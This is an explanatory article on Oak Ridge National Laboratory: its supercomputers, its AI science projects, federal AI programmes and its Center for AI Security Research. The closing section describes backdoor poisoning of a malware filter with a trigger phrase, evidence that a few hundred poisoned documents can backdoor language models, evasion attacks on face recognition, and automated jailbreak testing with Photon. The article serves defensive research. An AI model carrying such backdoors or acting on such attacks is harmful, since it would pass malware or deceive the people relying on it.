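# Oak Ridge, Tennessee: the national laboratory's supercomputers, its AI security research and the local dispute over data centres

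## What is Oak Ridge, and which supercomputers does its laboratory run?

Oak Ridge is a city of about 31,000 people in eastern Tennessee, about 25 miles west of Knoxville. The US Army built it from 1942 for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. The Army wanted a thinly settled inland site with plenty of electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that still generates the region's power, could supply that electricity. The long parallel ridges were also useful, because an explosion in one valley might not damage the plants in the next. The government took about 59,000 acres, gave many of the families there only weeks to leave, and fenced the land off. By 1945 the town had about 75,000 residents but did not appear on public maps.

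Most of the work was on uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Huge plants at Oak Ridge separated enough of it for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Scientists at X-10, a smaller site in another valley, ran a graphite reactor from November 1943 as a pilot for making plutonium. X-10 became Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) after the war, and the city's gates opened to the public in 1949. The federal government still owns a large part of the original land, now called the Oak Ridge Reservation. Proposals for private data centres on and around the reservation have started a local dispute.

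The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratory, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it day to day. UT-Battelle is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), part of the laboratory, operates its largest computers for researchers from inside and outside the laboratory. OLCF has deployed seven flagship machines since 2004, and the last four (Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier) each ranked as the fastest in the world for a time. In 2012, Titan became the first supercomputer to use GPUs at scale. GPUs are processors that do many simple calculations at once, and they now supply most of the computing power in scientific and AI computers.

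Scientists at universities, companies and other laboratories compete for time on these machines. The largest programme, INCITE, takes proposals every year, and reviewers judge both the science and whether the project needs a computer of this size. A separate DOE programme favours work close to the department's missions, and OLCF's director reserves some time for small or urgent projects. Researchers who publish their results use the machines for free, but a company that wants to keep its results private pays for the time.

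### Exascale, and why the number format matters

An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaflop. By convention, the calculations use 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits.

The usual evidence for such a speed is a score on TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking based on one test, High Performance Linpack. The computer solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, which takes roughly (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and its score is the number of operations divided by the running time. With 20 million unknowns, for example, the computer performs about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, which takes a little over an hour at 1.353 exaflops, the best speed Frontier has reached.

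Linpack can overstate how fast a computer runs scientific programs. It does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, whereas many scientific programs do little arithmetic per number and spend most of their time moving data. A companion test called HPCG imitates that second kind of work. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan, a computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, at 1.809 exaflops on Linpack and 17.41 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on HPCG, which is less than one per cent of its Linpack speed.

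AI adds a further complication, because neural networks can work with very coarse numbers. An 8-bit format (FP8) has at most 256 distinct values. The common 4-bit format (FP4) has only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, and software extends that range by giving blocks of numbers a shared scale factor. Circuits for short numbers are smaller, and more numbers fit through the same memory connection, so a chip can do many more operations on them each second. The rounding usually does little harm to a network's output, which depends on billions of weights together. It may spoil a simulation of a reactor or a climate, because each step's result feeds into the next over many thousands of steps.

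An "exaflop" of AI computing and an exaflop on TOP500 are different quantities, with no fixed conversion between them. For example, OLCF gives the theoretical speed of Lux, ORNL's new AI machine, as 40 exaflops in FP4, 20 in FP8 and 0.317 in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). The FP4 figure is about thirty times Frontier's Linpack score, but Lux's own Linpack score is 220.79 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's.

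A test called HPL-MxP lets the computer do most of its work in lower precision and then refine the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that Frontier scored 11.4 exaflops on this test in the November 2026 results, more than eight times its ordinary score. The test still measures performance on one carefully arranged algebra problem, so the score doesn't show how fast Frontier trains a language model.

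### Frontier

Frontier is ORNL's current flagship supercomputer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with AMD processors under a contract that DOE valued at more than $600 million, including technology development.

The machine has more than 9,000 nodes, each a self-contained computer. A node has one 64-core AMD EPYC central processor, which runs the operating system and organises the work, and four AMD Instinct MI250X GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic. Each GPU has 128 gigabytes of fast memory beside it, and the central processor has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A researcher's program divides a problem into pieces, such as small blocks of the atmosphere, and gives some to each GPU. Neighbouring blocks must exchange their edge values after every step of the simulation, so the network matters nearly as much as the processors.

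HPE's Slingshot network carries that traffic. Every node has four connections of 200 gigabits a second, attached directly to the GPUs so that data can bypass the central processor. The switches form groups, with direct links between every pair of groups, so a message can cross the machine in a few hops. The cabinets are packed too tightly for air to cool them. Pumps push about 6,000 gallons of water a minute through the system, and the water runs through metal plates that sit on the processors. The water can be fairly warm and still cool them, which saves most of the electricity that chillers would otherwise use.

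In May 2022 Frontier reached 1.102 exaflops on Linpack and became the first computer to pass an exaflop on the TOP500 list. It drew about 21.1 megawatts during the test, roughly the average demand of 17,000 American homes. Dividing speed by power gives its efficiency:

1.102 × 10^18 calculations a second ÷ 21.1 × 10^6 watts ≈ 52 × 10^9 calculations a second per watt.

Frontier achieved 52 gigaflops per watt. TOP500 (2020) lists its predecessor, Summit, at 148.60 petaflops on 10,096 kilowatts, or just under 15 gigaflops per watt. Frontier ran about seven times as fast on twice the power. El Capitan, a newer machine from the same two companies, reached 60.3 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024).

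The same 2024 list gives Frontier's current score as 1.353 exaflops, about 23 per cent above its debut. Little of the gain came from extra hardware. TOP500 counts both processor cores and GPU compute units as "cores". Each node has 64 of the former and 220 of the latter in each of its four GPUs, or 944 in total. The 9,066,176 cores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) therefore correspond to 9,604 nodes, about 4 per cent more than the 9,248 used in the 2022 run. Most of the improvement must have come from better software and settings, along with a higher power draw.

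Frontier led the ranking for five lists, until El Capitan overtook it in November 2024. Frontier fell to third in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with no GPUs, entered at the top with 2.198 exaflops. 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the order was the same on the newest list, from November 2026. Only five computers on that list are exascale: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and JUPITER Booster in Germany.

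Frontier ranks third only among the machines whose owners enter them in TOP500. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems that it did not submit. The large AI companies also have little reason to take part. According to 翁, just 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, which the organisers attributed to new hardware going into AI clusters instead. Frontier is certainly among the most powerful computers open to scientists, but its rank is a poor guide to how it compares with the data centres in which companies train their models.

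ORNL's own staff use Frontier too, including its Center for AI Security Research, which has run security tests of AI models on it.

### Lux

DOE announced Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, on 27 October 2025. Lux is the first major addition to DOE's computers for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to join the national laboratories' computing, data and experimental facilities into one research system.

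It is much smaller than Frontier, but its newer chips are better suited to AI. According to OLCF, it has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs, with eight in each of its more than 500 nodes. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, over twice as much as a Frontier GPU, so a large model fits on fewer of them. Each also has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection.

Lux's software also differs from that of a traditional supercomputer, which runs jobs from a queue and frees each program's nodes when it finishes. Lux supports this through a scheduler called Slurm, but it also runs Kubernetes, the system that cloud companies use to keep services running permanently. A laboratory could leave a trained model running on Lux and have instruments elsewhere send it data at any hour. Lux also has access to Orion, the 600-petabyte file store that Frontier writes to, so a team can run a simulation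 on Frontier and then use Lux to train a model on the results without copying them.

Lux's 20 exaflops are equal to around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which does about two petaflops in FP8. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's installed AI computing power, which Epoch AI, a research group, estimates at more than 15 million H100s, in the figures that 翁 cited. ORNL's director, Stephen Streiffer, said that Lux would deliver about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers, according to Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). That claim is hard to check without a number format or a named machine to compare it with.

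Lux also took about a year to go from announcement to use, which is quick for a supercomputer but twice as long as its partners had promised. In October 2025 they planned to have it online within six months, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters it was the fastest deployment of a computer this size that she had seen. In a later post, written before October 2026, AMD described the machine as still under construction and expected funded projects to start that October, more than five months after the original date. Lux had run at full scale by 16 November 2026, when OLCF reported its debut at 14th place on TOP500. Four days later Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that it was live.

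Oracle's part in Lux most likely shrank or disappeared before the machine opened, though no partner appears to have announced this. In the original announcement, Lux was to "leverage the Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", and an Oracle executive promised in the press release from AMD (2025) that the company would deliver infrastructure for it. AMD's later post describes the processors, networking and software but doesn't mention Oracle, and neither does OLCF's page on the finished machine.

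### Discovery

Discovery is the successor to Frontier, a general scientific computer that is also meant to be good at AI. HPE will build Discovery on its new GX5000 platform, with upcoming AMD central processors, code-named Venice, and AMD's MI430X GPUs.

The choice of GPU matters because chip designers have been giving less room to 64-bit arithmetic. Most of the demand for these chips now comes from AI companies, which have little use for it. The MI430X is a variant for customers who still need 64-bit arithmetic. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision", meaning the chip has circuits for 64-bit numbers and does not need to build each result from several lower-precision steps.

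AMD calls the rest of the design "Bandwidth Everywhere". It has more memory than the first exascale machines and moves data faster, both within each node and across the whole network. This is meant to address the weakness that HPCG exposes, because programs that already spend most of their time fetching data may benefit much more from faster access to memory than from faster arithmetic. Storage is also designed for bandwidth, with a new HPE system based on DAOS, open-source software that spreads data over many solid-state drives so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. According to AMD, programs written for Frontier will move to Discovery without trouble, and the new machine will do more work for a comparable power bill.

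All these claims come from the companies selling the machine, and nobody can test them yet. The machine also has no official speed. OLCF expects "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system, and Streiffer told Reuters that he expected enormous gains but could not predict their size.

AMD said ORNL expects HPE to deliver Discovery's hardware in 2028 and users to start work in 2029, so reports that give either date are right. Such a gap is normal for this kind of machine because engineers need months to install the cabinets, find faulty parts and run acceptance tests before outsiders can rely on it.

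None of the October 2025 announcements gives a date for switching Frontier off, but the laboratory has kept earlier machines running after their successors arrived. Titan ran for about a year after Summit arrived, and Summit ran until November 2024, more than two years after Frontier set its record. If OLCF allows a similar overlap, Frontier will run until at least 2029, when it will be seven years old.

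### The billion-dollar partnership

Press reports described Lux and Discovery as a single $1 billion partnership between DOE and AMD. A DOE official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) applies the new model of shared investment only to Lux. Discovery comes under "the traditional procurement model", which means that DOE held a competition and is buying the machine from HPE, much as it bought Frontier. The billion dollars covers both machines and mixes public with private money, but the announcements do not give the proportions. Frontier alone cost more than $600 million, so Discovery probably accounts for most of the total, and most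 of that would be public money. The private contribution could well be a good deal smaller than the headlines suggested.

Under the official terms for Lux, AMD invests alongside DOE, and OLCF operates the machine on DOE's behalf. The terms do not make clear who legally owns the hardware. OLCF counts 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, equal to 400 nodes running continuously. Half of them go to the Genesis Mission. The other half are for paying customers, public or private, whose results can stay confidential. AMD uses time from this paid half for its own development and testing, and it can offer some of the remainder to partners it chooses.

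The minimum purchase excludes small customers. A buyer must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 nodes running continuously. The paid half of Lux totals 875,000 node-hours over the same period, which is enough for five customers buying the minimum, or fewer after AMD takes its share.

It is less certain whether AMD pays for its hours or receives them in return for its investment. One outside analyst believes AMD buys them from ORNL at a rate that covers the laboratory's costs, but this is not an official term of the deal. Either way, AMD's engineers can test their software on thousands of GPUs at once, on scientific problems that few customers would bring them, and the company gets a prominent showcase in a market that Nvidia dominates. DOE got a machine in about a year. The official who spoke to Reuters said the department intended these to be the first of many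 such partnerships.

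## What is the laboratory's AI for, and how does it fit national plans?

ORNL's scientists mostly use AI for narrow jobs inside larger research projects, such as measuring leaves in photographs, correcting a 3D printer as it works or adding detail to a coarse climate map. Through the Genesis Mission, the White House wants AI to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

### Plant imaging: OPAL

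The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) connects automated experiments at four national laboratories, according to ORNL's *First-of-its-kind automated root imaging platform speeds plant discoveries*. ORNL's part is a greenhouse where a conveyor carries plants past cameras day and night. Biologists use the images to compare traits such as height, leaf area and colour across many varieties. One aim is to find plants that can take up valuable metals from the soil.

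*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day trial of 360 pennycress plants grown with different amounts of nickel. Every hour, software prepared the new images and sent them to Frontier, where a neural network marked which pixels belonged to the plant, producing an outline called a mask. Ordinary code then used the image and the mask to calculate the plant's traits, which it put in a shared data store.

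A biologist could then type a question in English, such as which five plants had the largest leaves. A language model turned the question into code. The system ran the code and returned it with the answer, so the biologist could check the method. If the masks did not exist yet, the model wrote a plan and asked the biologist to approve it before using Frontier.

On 3 May 2026 the system detected that the leaf area of five plants had dropped by more than 30 per cent within the day, and suggested a watering fault. Technicians watered the plants, and four of the five had recovered by the next morning. Under the old method, nobody would have had results until the trial ended.

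AMD advertises that this work cut analysis time from 168 hours to less than one minute, a speed-up of more than 10,000 times. ORNL's *Transforming biodesign for the nation’s energy and security* gives the same two times but doesn't explain what the 168 hours measured. That figure is exactly seven days, so it is probably the total time scientists waited for a result, including nights.

Rosendo and colleagues use a much smaller baseline. The manual analysis took a scientist about two hours a day for six days, or 12 hours of work. They estimate that the speed-up was roughly 600-fold, about a seventeenth of the advertised figure.

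The "less than one minute" figure also applies only when Frontier has already made the masks. Making new masks for eight plants takes about five minutes, or between 30 minutes and two hours when other users' jobs are waiting. In the slowest case, the system is only six times as fast as manual work, which takes 12 hours, but it extracts about 100 times as many traits as the scientist did.

The hourly processing uses no language model, so fairly conventional automation probably accounts for most of the time saved. The paper also gives no error rate for the traits or for the model's interpretations, and one of its sample answers rests on weak evidence. The model ranked five plants with leaf areas between 107 and 110 square millimetres, then recommended two of the varieties as promising for nickel-rich soils, based on differences of under 3 per cent between single plants.

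### Metal printing: LOOP

The most common kind of metal 3D printer spreads a thin layer of powder, melts part of it with a laser and repeats this until the object is complete. Uneven heating can leave pores inside the object or stresses that later bend or crack it. Manufacturers usually look for these flaws after printing, when it is too late to prevent them.

LOOP is an AI system that monitors a part during 3D printing and automatically adjusts the process, according to ORNL. Stephen DeWitt, a computational scientist at the laboratory, demonstrated it at an AI exhibition in Washington in May 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *橡樹嶺國家實驗室展尖端AI科學 助3D列印、量子研究加速* (2026) covers the demonstration but gives no figure for how much the parts improved.

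In an earlier, related project, ORNL researchers trained a machine-learning program on sensor data from the printer and on inspections of the finished parts. It detected flaws of about half a millimetre 90 per cent of the time. Correcting a flaw is harder, because the controller must also predict how a change in one place will affect the rest of the part as it cools.

INTERSECT's *Autonomous Additive Manufacturing* describes an ORNL project that tackles this by simulating heat and stress alongside the printer. The project aims to bring the stresses left in the metal at least twice as close to the desired pattern as current methods do, but it has not yet done so. Nothing connects the project to LOOP, which has been demonstrated but so far has no published measurements to support it.

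### A large weather and climate model: ORBIT-2

ORBIT-2 is an AI model for downscaling, which means turning a coarse weather or climate map into a finer one. A planner might have rainfall data for squares 28 kilometres wide but need it for squares 7 kilometres wide. The model does not forecast. If a storm is in the wrong region on the coarse map, it will probably be in the wrong region on the fine map too.

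Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORBIT-2*, trained it on pairs of coarse and fine maps covering about four decades. The main difficulty was the cost of attention, the step in which the network compares every patch of a map with every other patch. With N patches, the cost grows with N². They cut the map into T tiles and compared patches only within each tile, which reduces the cost to

T × (N/T)² = N²/T.

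If the tiles stay the same size as the map grows, T grows with N, and the amount of computation rises only in proportion to N. The tiles overlap slightly to prevent seams at the edges. Using 16 tiles made the program 1.9 times as fast rather than 16 times, partly because of the overlaps and partly because attention is only part of the computation.

The largest version has 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. It ran on 4,096 nodes, a little under half of Frontier, or 32,768 GPUs if each GPU module is counted as two, as in the paper. It ran at 1.8 exaflops, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, so that speed is not comparable with Frontier's TOP500 score.

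The paper tests accuracy only on much smaller versions, with up to 126 million parameters. Its main measure is R², the share of the variation in the real data that the model reproduces, where 1 is perfect. Over the United States at a resolution of 7 kilometres, the 126-million-parameter version scored 0.999 for daily minimum temperature and 0.979 for rain and snow.

These scores are less impressive than they look, partly because most of the variation in temperature comes from season and place, which are easy to get right. A version with 9.5 million parameters scored 0.991 even though its typical error was 3.8 degrees Celsius. The larger version cut that error to 0.5 degrees, but its R² was barely higher. In the American tests, the model was also given a coarse copy of the observations it had to reconstruct. On worldwide rainfall, without that help or any extra training, it scored 0.90 against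 NASA satellite data. That score is probably the best guide to how well it would do in places with few weather stations, where downscaling is most useful.

ORBIT-2 grew out of a larger forecasting model. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) scaled that model to 113 billion parameters and tested its speed on 49,152 GPUs.

### FASST, the plan that Congress did not pass

In 2024 DOE proposed a national programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The programme would prepare the department's scientific data for AI, build very large AI computers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and apply them to science, energy and national security. DOE also wanted its own experts to be able to evaluate commercial AI models, so that the government would not have to rely on the companies' claims about the risks.

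Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill for the plan, the Department of Energy AI Act, in July 2024. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all, and created AI research centres at the national laboratories. The plan drew on all 17 DOE laboratories. ORNL already had two obvious contributions, Frontier and its Center for AI Security Research.

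The bill lapsed in January 2025, and Congress never provided the $12 billion. It did fund a small part of the same idea under the next president. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave DOE $150 million to prepare scientific data, build AI models and share the models through an "American science cloud".

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order gave the Department of Energy 270 days to try to show the combined research platform working on at least one scientific problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it the largest mobilisation of federal science since Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on existing budgets, private partners and later decisions by Congress.

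In December 2025 DOE announced the mission's first awards, $320 million for scientific AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026 it announced 278 research projects and more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The mission's stated challenges include chronic disease, the power grid and faster weapons design.

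Only a small part of the $5 billion is for those projects. According to AIP, just over $250 million from DOE's budget pays for the research awards, an average of about $900,000 each. The defence department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and a further $1.3 billion later. Companies and other partners promised another $800 million or more, but some of this may be in kind. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI usage and cloud credits. DOE made more awards in October, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

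ORNL is involved in about 15 per cent of the July projects, leading nine and contributing to 32 others. Several continue work it had already started. DeWitt, who demonstrated LOOP, leads a project to build AI models for materials and manufacturing. Dan Lu and Dali Wang, two members of the ORBIT-2 team, lead projects on water. Wang's includes forecasts of river flow and temperature for power plants in the TVA region.

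The Genesis Mission kept most of FASST's technical plan, which combined shared data, large computers and scientific models, with the national laboratories at the centre. The legal basis changed from a proposed law to an executive order, which a later president can revoke. Other federal agencies and hundreds of companies and universities joined, and the programme gained a numerical goal.

DOE had also wanted to evaluate the dangers of AI under FASST, a goal that became less prominent but did not disappear. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), revised in May 2026, opens with the Genesis Mission but further down still lists tests of whether AI models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

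### ORNL and the American Science Cloud

Researchers use the Genesis platform through software called the American Science Cloud. ORNL describes it as a secure cloud that connects the computers, instruments and data of all 17 DOE laboratories, and says its own work on the cloud gives the Genesis Mission "foundational support".

OPAL is an early example of how it works. The cloud hosted the chat program, stored the image model until Frontier needed it, and gave the program access to language models through a single gateway. It also held the plant data, so biologists could ask questions without accounts on Frontier. Another service recorded every step, including which model version produced each result, and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The plant team had to supply only the parts specific to its work, such as the image model and the names of the traits.

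The platform is still incomplete. Its data store and recording service were not fully integrated when Rosendo and colleagues wrote in September 2026. Their trial connected a greenhouse and a supercomputer that both belong to ORNL. They left tests across several laboratories for later work, although connecting laboratories is the main purpose of a national cloud.

### The case for public AI computing, and the doubts

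Companies build AI for paying customers, and few of them will pay to study nickel in pennycress or rainfall in countries with sparse weather records. Public machines let scientists study such problems and publish what they find. DOE also owns instruments and decades of data that no company has. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, wants to link these resources into an "internet of science". A shared platform could also save money, because each team would otherwise build its own version of the services that OPAL borrowed.

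Critics doubt that the money is new. They find the mission's goals hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to federal science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Gil told Axios that Congress needs to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. In November 2026 he also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). But his appeal to Congress partly supports the critics' doubts, because without new appropriations a bigger Genesis Mission would probably leave less money for other work.

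Another worry is that DOE depends on its suppliers. AMD makes the processors in Frontier, Lux and Discovery, and has invited funded researchers to work with it on "repeatable success stories". DOE's best reply is that it buys from several companies (Aurora, at Argonne, uses Intel chips) and that its software is becoming easier to move. In OPAL, engineers can replace the language model without rewriting the program that uses it, and can move the image processing to another supercomputer mostly by changing a configuration file. This makes it easier to leave a supplier, but DOE would still have to buy its next machine from one of very few companies.

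The goal itself may be the hardest part to check, because there is no agreed unit of scientific output. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year (1.072¹⁰ ≈ 2). Counting papers would be a poor way to measure that growth now that AI makes them so much easier to write.

Faster analysis is a poor substitute too. If AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

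1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Gil has spoken of accelerating research a hundredfold. If AI sped up half the work in a project that much, the whole project would go only 1.98 times as fast. The plants in the nickel trial still needed 40 days to grow. If the six days of manual analysis would have followed that growth, removing them shortens the project from 46 days to 40, or by 13 per cent, however fast the computer is. The biologists involved expect their productivity to at least double in projects where analysis is the bottleneck.

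ORNL says that every Genesis project must rigorously evaluate whether AI speeds up discovery or improves it in other ways, such as better predictions. This requirement is sensible because it counts benefits other than speed, such as saving plants that run short of water during a trial. But the teams will be judging their own methods, in projects that are also supposed to lay the groundwork for further investment. Outside reviewers would give a more reliable answer by comparing these projects with similar ones that did not use AI.

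## What does the Center for AI Security Research do, and what has it shown?

ORNL's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) grew out of a medical project. From about 2016 the laboratory held health records for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Edmon Begoli, a computer scientist there, worked on machine-learning models that used these records to study cancer and prevent suicides. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum where journalists question national-security officials, that nobody then knew whether the team could safely share a trained model, because an outsider might reconstruct patients' data from it. Nobody knew how far to trust a model downloaded from another institution either, he said, since somebody could have tampered with it.

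The centre opened in September 2023, according to ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. Begoli became its director. Amir Sadovnik, another founder and a former assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, became its research lead. Its first partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate. They started with four fields where ORNL already had expertise: cybersecurity, biometrics (recognising people by their faces or other physical features), analysis of satellite images and maps, and nuclear non-proliferation.

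At the launch, ORNL warned that attackers could corrupt a model by planting bad examples in its training data, or fool a car's vision system with a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign. It also warned of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings and videos. A colleague of Begoli's later spent about two hours and $20 making one that blended the two men's faces and voices.

### How securing AI differs from cybersecurity and alignment

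Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find and fix the lines an attacker exploits. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it across billions of parameters, none of which has a clear meaning alone. "I can build it, but I don't know exactly how it's learning," Sadovnik said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*. An attacker can exploit such a model even if its code has no bugs.

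Begoli's example is a malware filter trained on PDF files. An attacker with access to the training data adds a particular phrase to the harmless files, and the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of safety. Later the attacker puts the phrase in an infected file, and the filter lets the file through. The filter would probably pass its usual tests, because they measure how often it is right about ordinary files. Other developers may then adapt the poisoned model, sometimes through six or seven rounds of changes, and unknowingly pass on the weakness.

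In 2024 Sadovnik cited research in which attackers could poison a language model by controlling only about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its training data. Later work at other institutions suggests that what matters is the number of malicious documents, rather than their percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden weakness in a model with 600 million parameters and in one with 13 billion, even though the larger model had over 20 times as much training data.

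That result strengthens Begoli's case for certifying data before training, much as inspectors check food, because finding the poison in a finished model is very difficult. But certification can be too strict, since a malware filter trained only on old, trusted files will miss new kinds of malware. Sadovnik suggested giving doubtful data less weight in training instead of excluding it, though he called the methods for doing this immature.

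AI security also differs from alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A model with good goals could still misread a stop sign with tape on it, while one that resists every outside attack could still pursue a goal that harms people. The two fields overlap in jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Begoli wanted CAISER to examine whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, but Sadovnik said this was not its main focus. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), which Sadovnik co-wrote, describes his work at the centre as investigating threats "to and from AI".

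### The centre's research

ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* divides the work into assessments of whole AI systems, large-scale testing, research on vulnerabilities, and very small models.

A whole-system assessment covers the hardware, software, data sources and users as well as the model. The centre has a test network for AI-based cyber defences, called the Cybersecurity Operations Research Range, which can simulate large-scale activity and malware behaviour. Researchers can use it to see how a defence copes with a busy network, which a test on a fixed set of files would not show.

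The very small models, known as TinyML, run on microcontrollers, the cheap low-power chips found in household appliances. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* lists surveillance drones and long-lasting sensor networks as possible uses. ORNL wants these models to keep working under attack, but its public descriptions don't include measurements of how well they do so.

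Much of the vulnerability research concerns evasion attacks, which alter a model's input but not the model itself. In ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, Begoli describes altering a photograph for a passport-style face check. The picture still looked like him to a person, but the biometric system identified him as someone else. He said human traffickers already use this kind of attack. The account omits the system's name and the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

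Some of the work is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studies how to detect polyglot files, which are valid as two different file types at once, and how to make them harmless. An attacker can use such a file to get past a security program that checks it as only one of the two types. Sadovnik is a co-author, and CAISER's researchers gave a presentation on the subject at a summit they organised.

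CAISER has described its Lantern software in more detail in *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025). The paper criticises how researchers usually test evasion attacks, which is to run an attack on a large set of images and report the attack success rate, the percentage of images that the model then gets wrong. A real attacker may need only one image to work, such as a passport photograph, and can keep adjusting the attack until it does.

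An evasion attack on a model f starts with an image x and looks for a small change δ that gives

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than a limit ε.

A larger ε makes the attack easier but also more visible. In Lantern, the user uploads an image, picks a model and an attack, marks the area that the attack may alter and adjusts settings such as ε. The program displays the original image, the altered one and the difference between them. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks. Lantern adds an interface that lets people use and adapt those attacks with little or no programming.

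The paper has two worked examples. In the first, the user tries to make an image classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the bumper. The paper describes the attack as successful because the model classified the altered image as a minivan, but that would be a failure, so "minivan" is probably a mistake for "sports car". In the second, the user attacks a face-recognition model. With the default settings, the changes become obvious when ε is above 0.1. The user gets a subtler result by adjusting other settings, including how the program measures the size of a change.

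These examples show what Lantern does but are a weak test of whether it helps. Young and colleagues do not compare people using Lantern with people using the original library, and they report no success rate on a larger set of images. They suggest adding tools that would give more quantitative results.

### Photon

Lantern helps a person refine one attack, while Photon automates the search for attacks and runs it on the Frontier supercomputer. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Begoli said Photon is needed because people take months to assess a model that an agency may want to deploy within a month. ORNL introduced Photon in March 2026, according to Jamison's *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (2026).

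Photon adapts DeepHyper, an ORNL tool for tuning neural networks. Before training a network, developers must choose settings such as the number of layers and the size of each learning step. DeepHyper tries many combinations at once and uses the results to choose the next ones. In Photon, the settings describe an attack, and the tool searches for those that most reduce the target model's performance.

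Photon starts its search with attacks from the scientific literature. It spends part of its effort improving the ones that work and the rest looking for new weaknesses, and it stops when the model's performance stops getting worse. The attack programs run separately, without a central manager assigning tasks, and share their results. Each can quickly build on another's successful attack without having to wait for slow tests to finish.

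ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* gives two performance figures. Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, and it kept 1,920 of Frontier's GPUs, about 5 per cent of the machine, more than 95 per cent busy. ORNL does not say whether both figures come from the same run. If they do, the rate is

60,000 prompts an hour ÷ 1,920 GPUs ≈ 31 prompts per GPU per hour,

or one every two minutes or so. Language models often answer in seconds, so each test probably involves more than one short reply from a model on a single GPU. The target may be large enough to need several GPUs, for example, or a second model may have to judge each answer.

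ORNL says that human testers could need years to get similar results. One person trying a prompt every minute would take 1,000 hours to get through 60,000, or about six months of full-time work. A team of ten would need two and a half weeks. ORNL's estimate of years is fair if each prompt takes several minutes to devise, or if Photon runs for many hours. ORNL also argues that Photon chooses its tests better because the attack programs learn from one another, but it has published no side-by-side trial with human testers.

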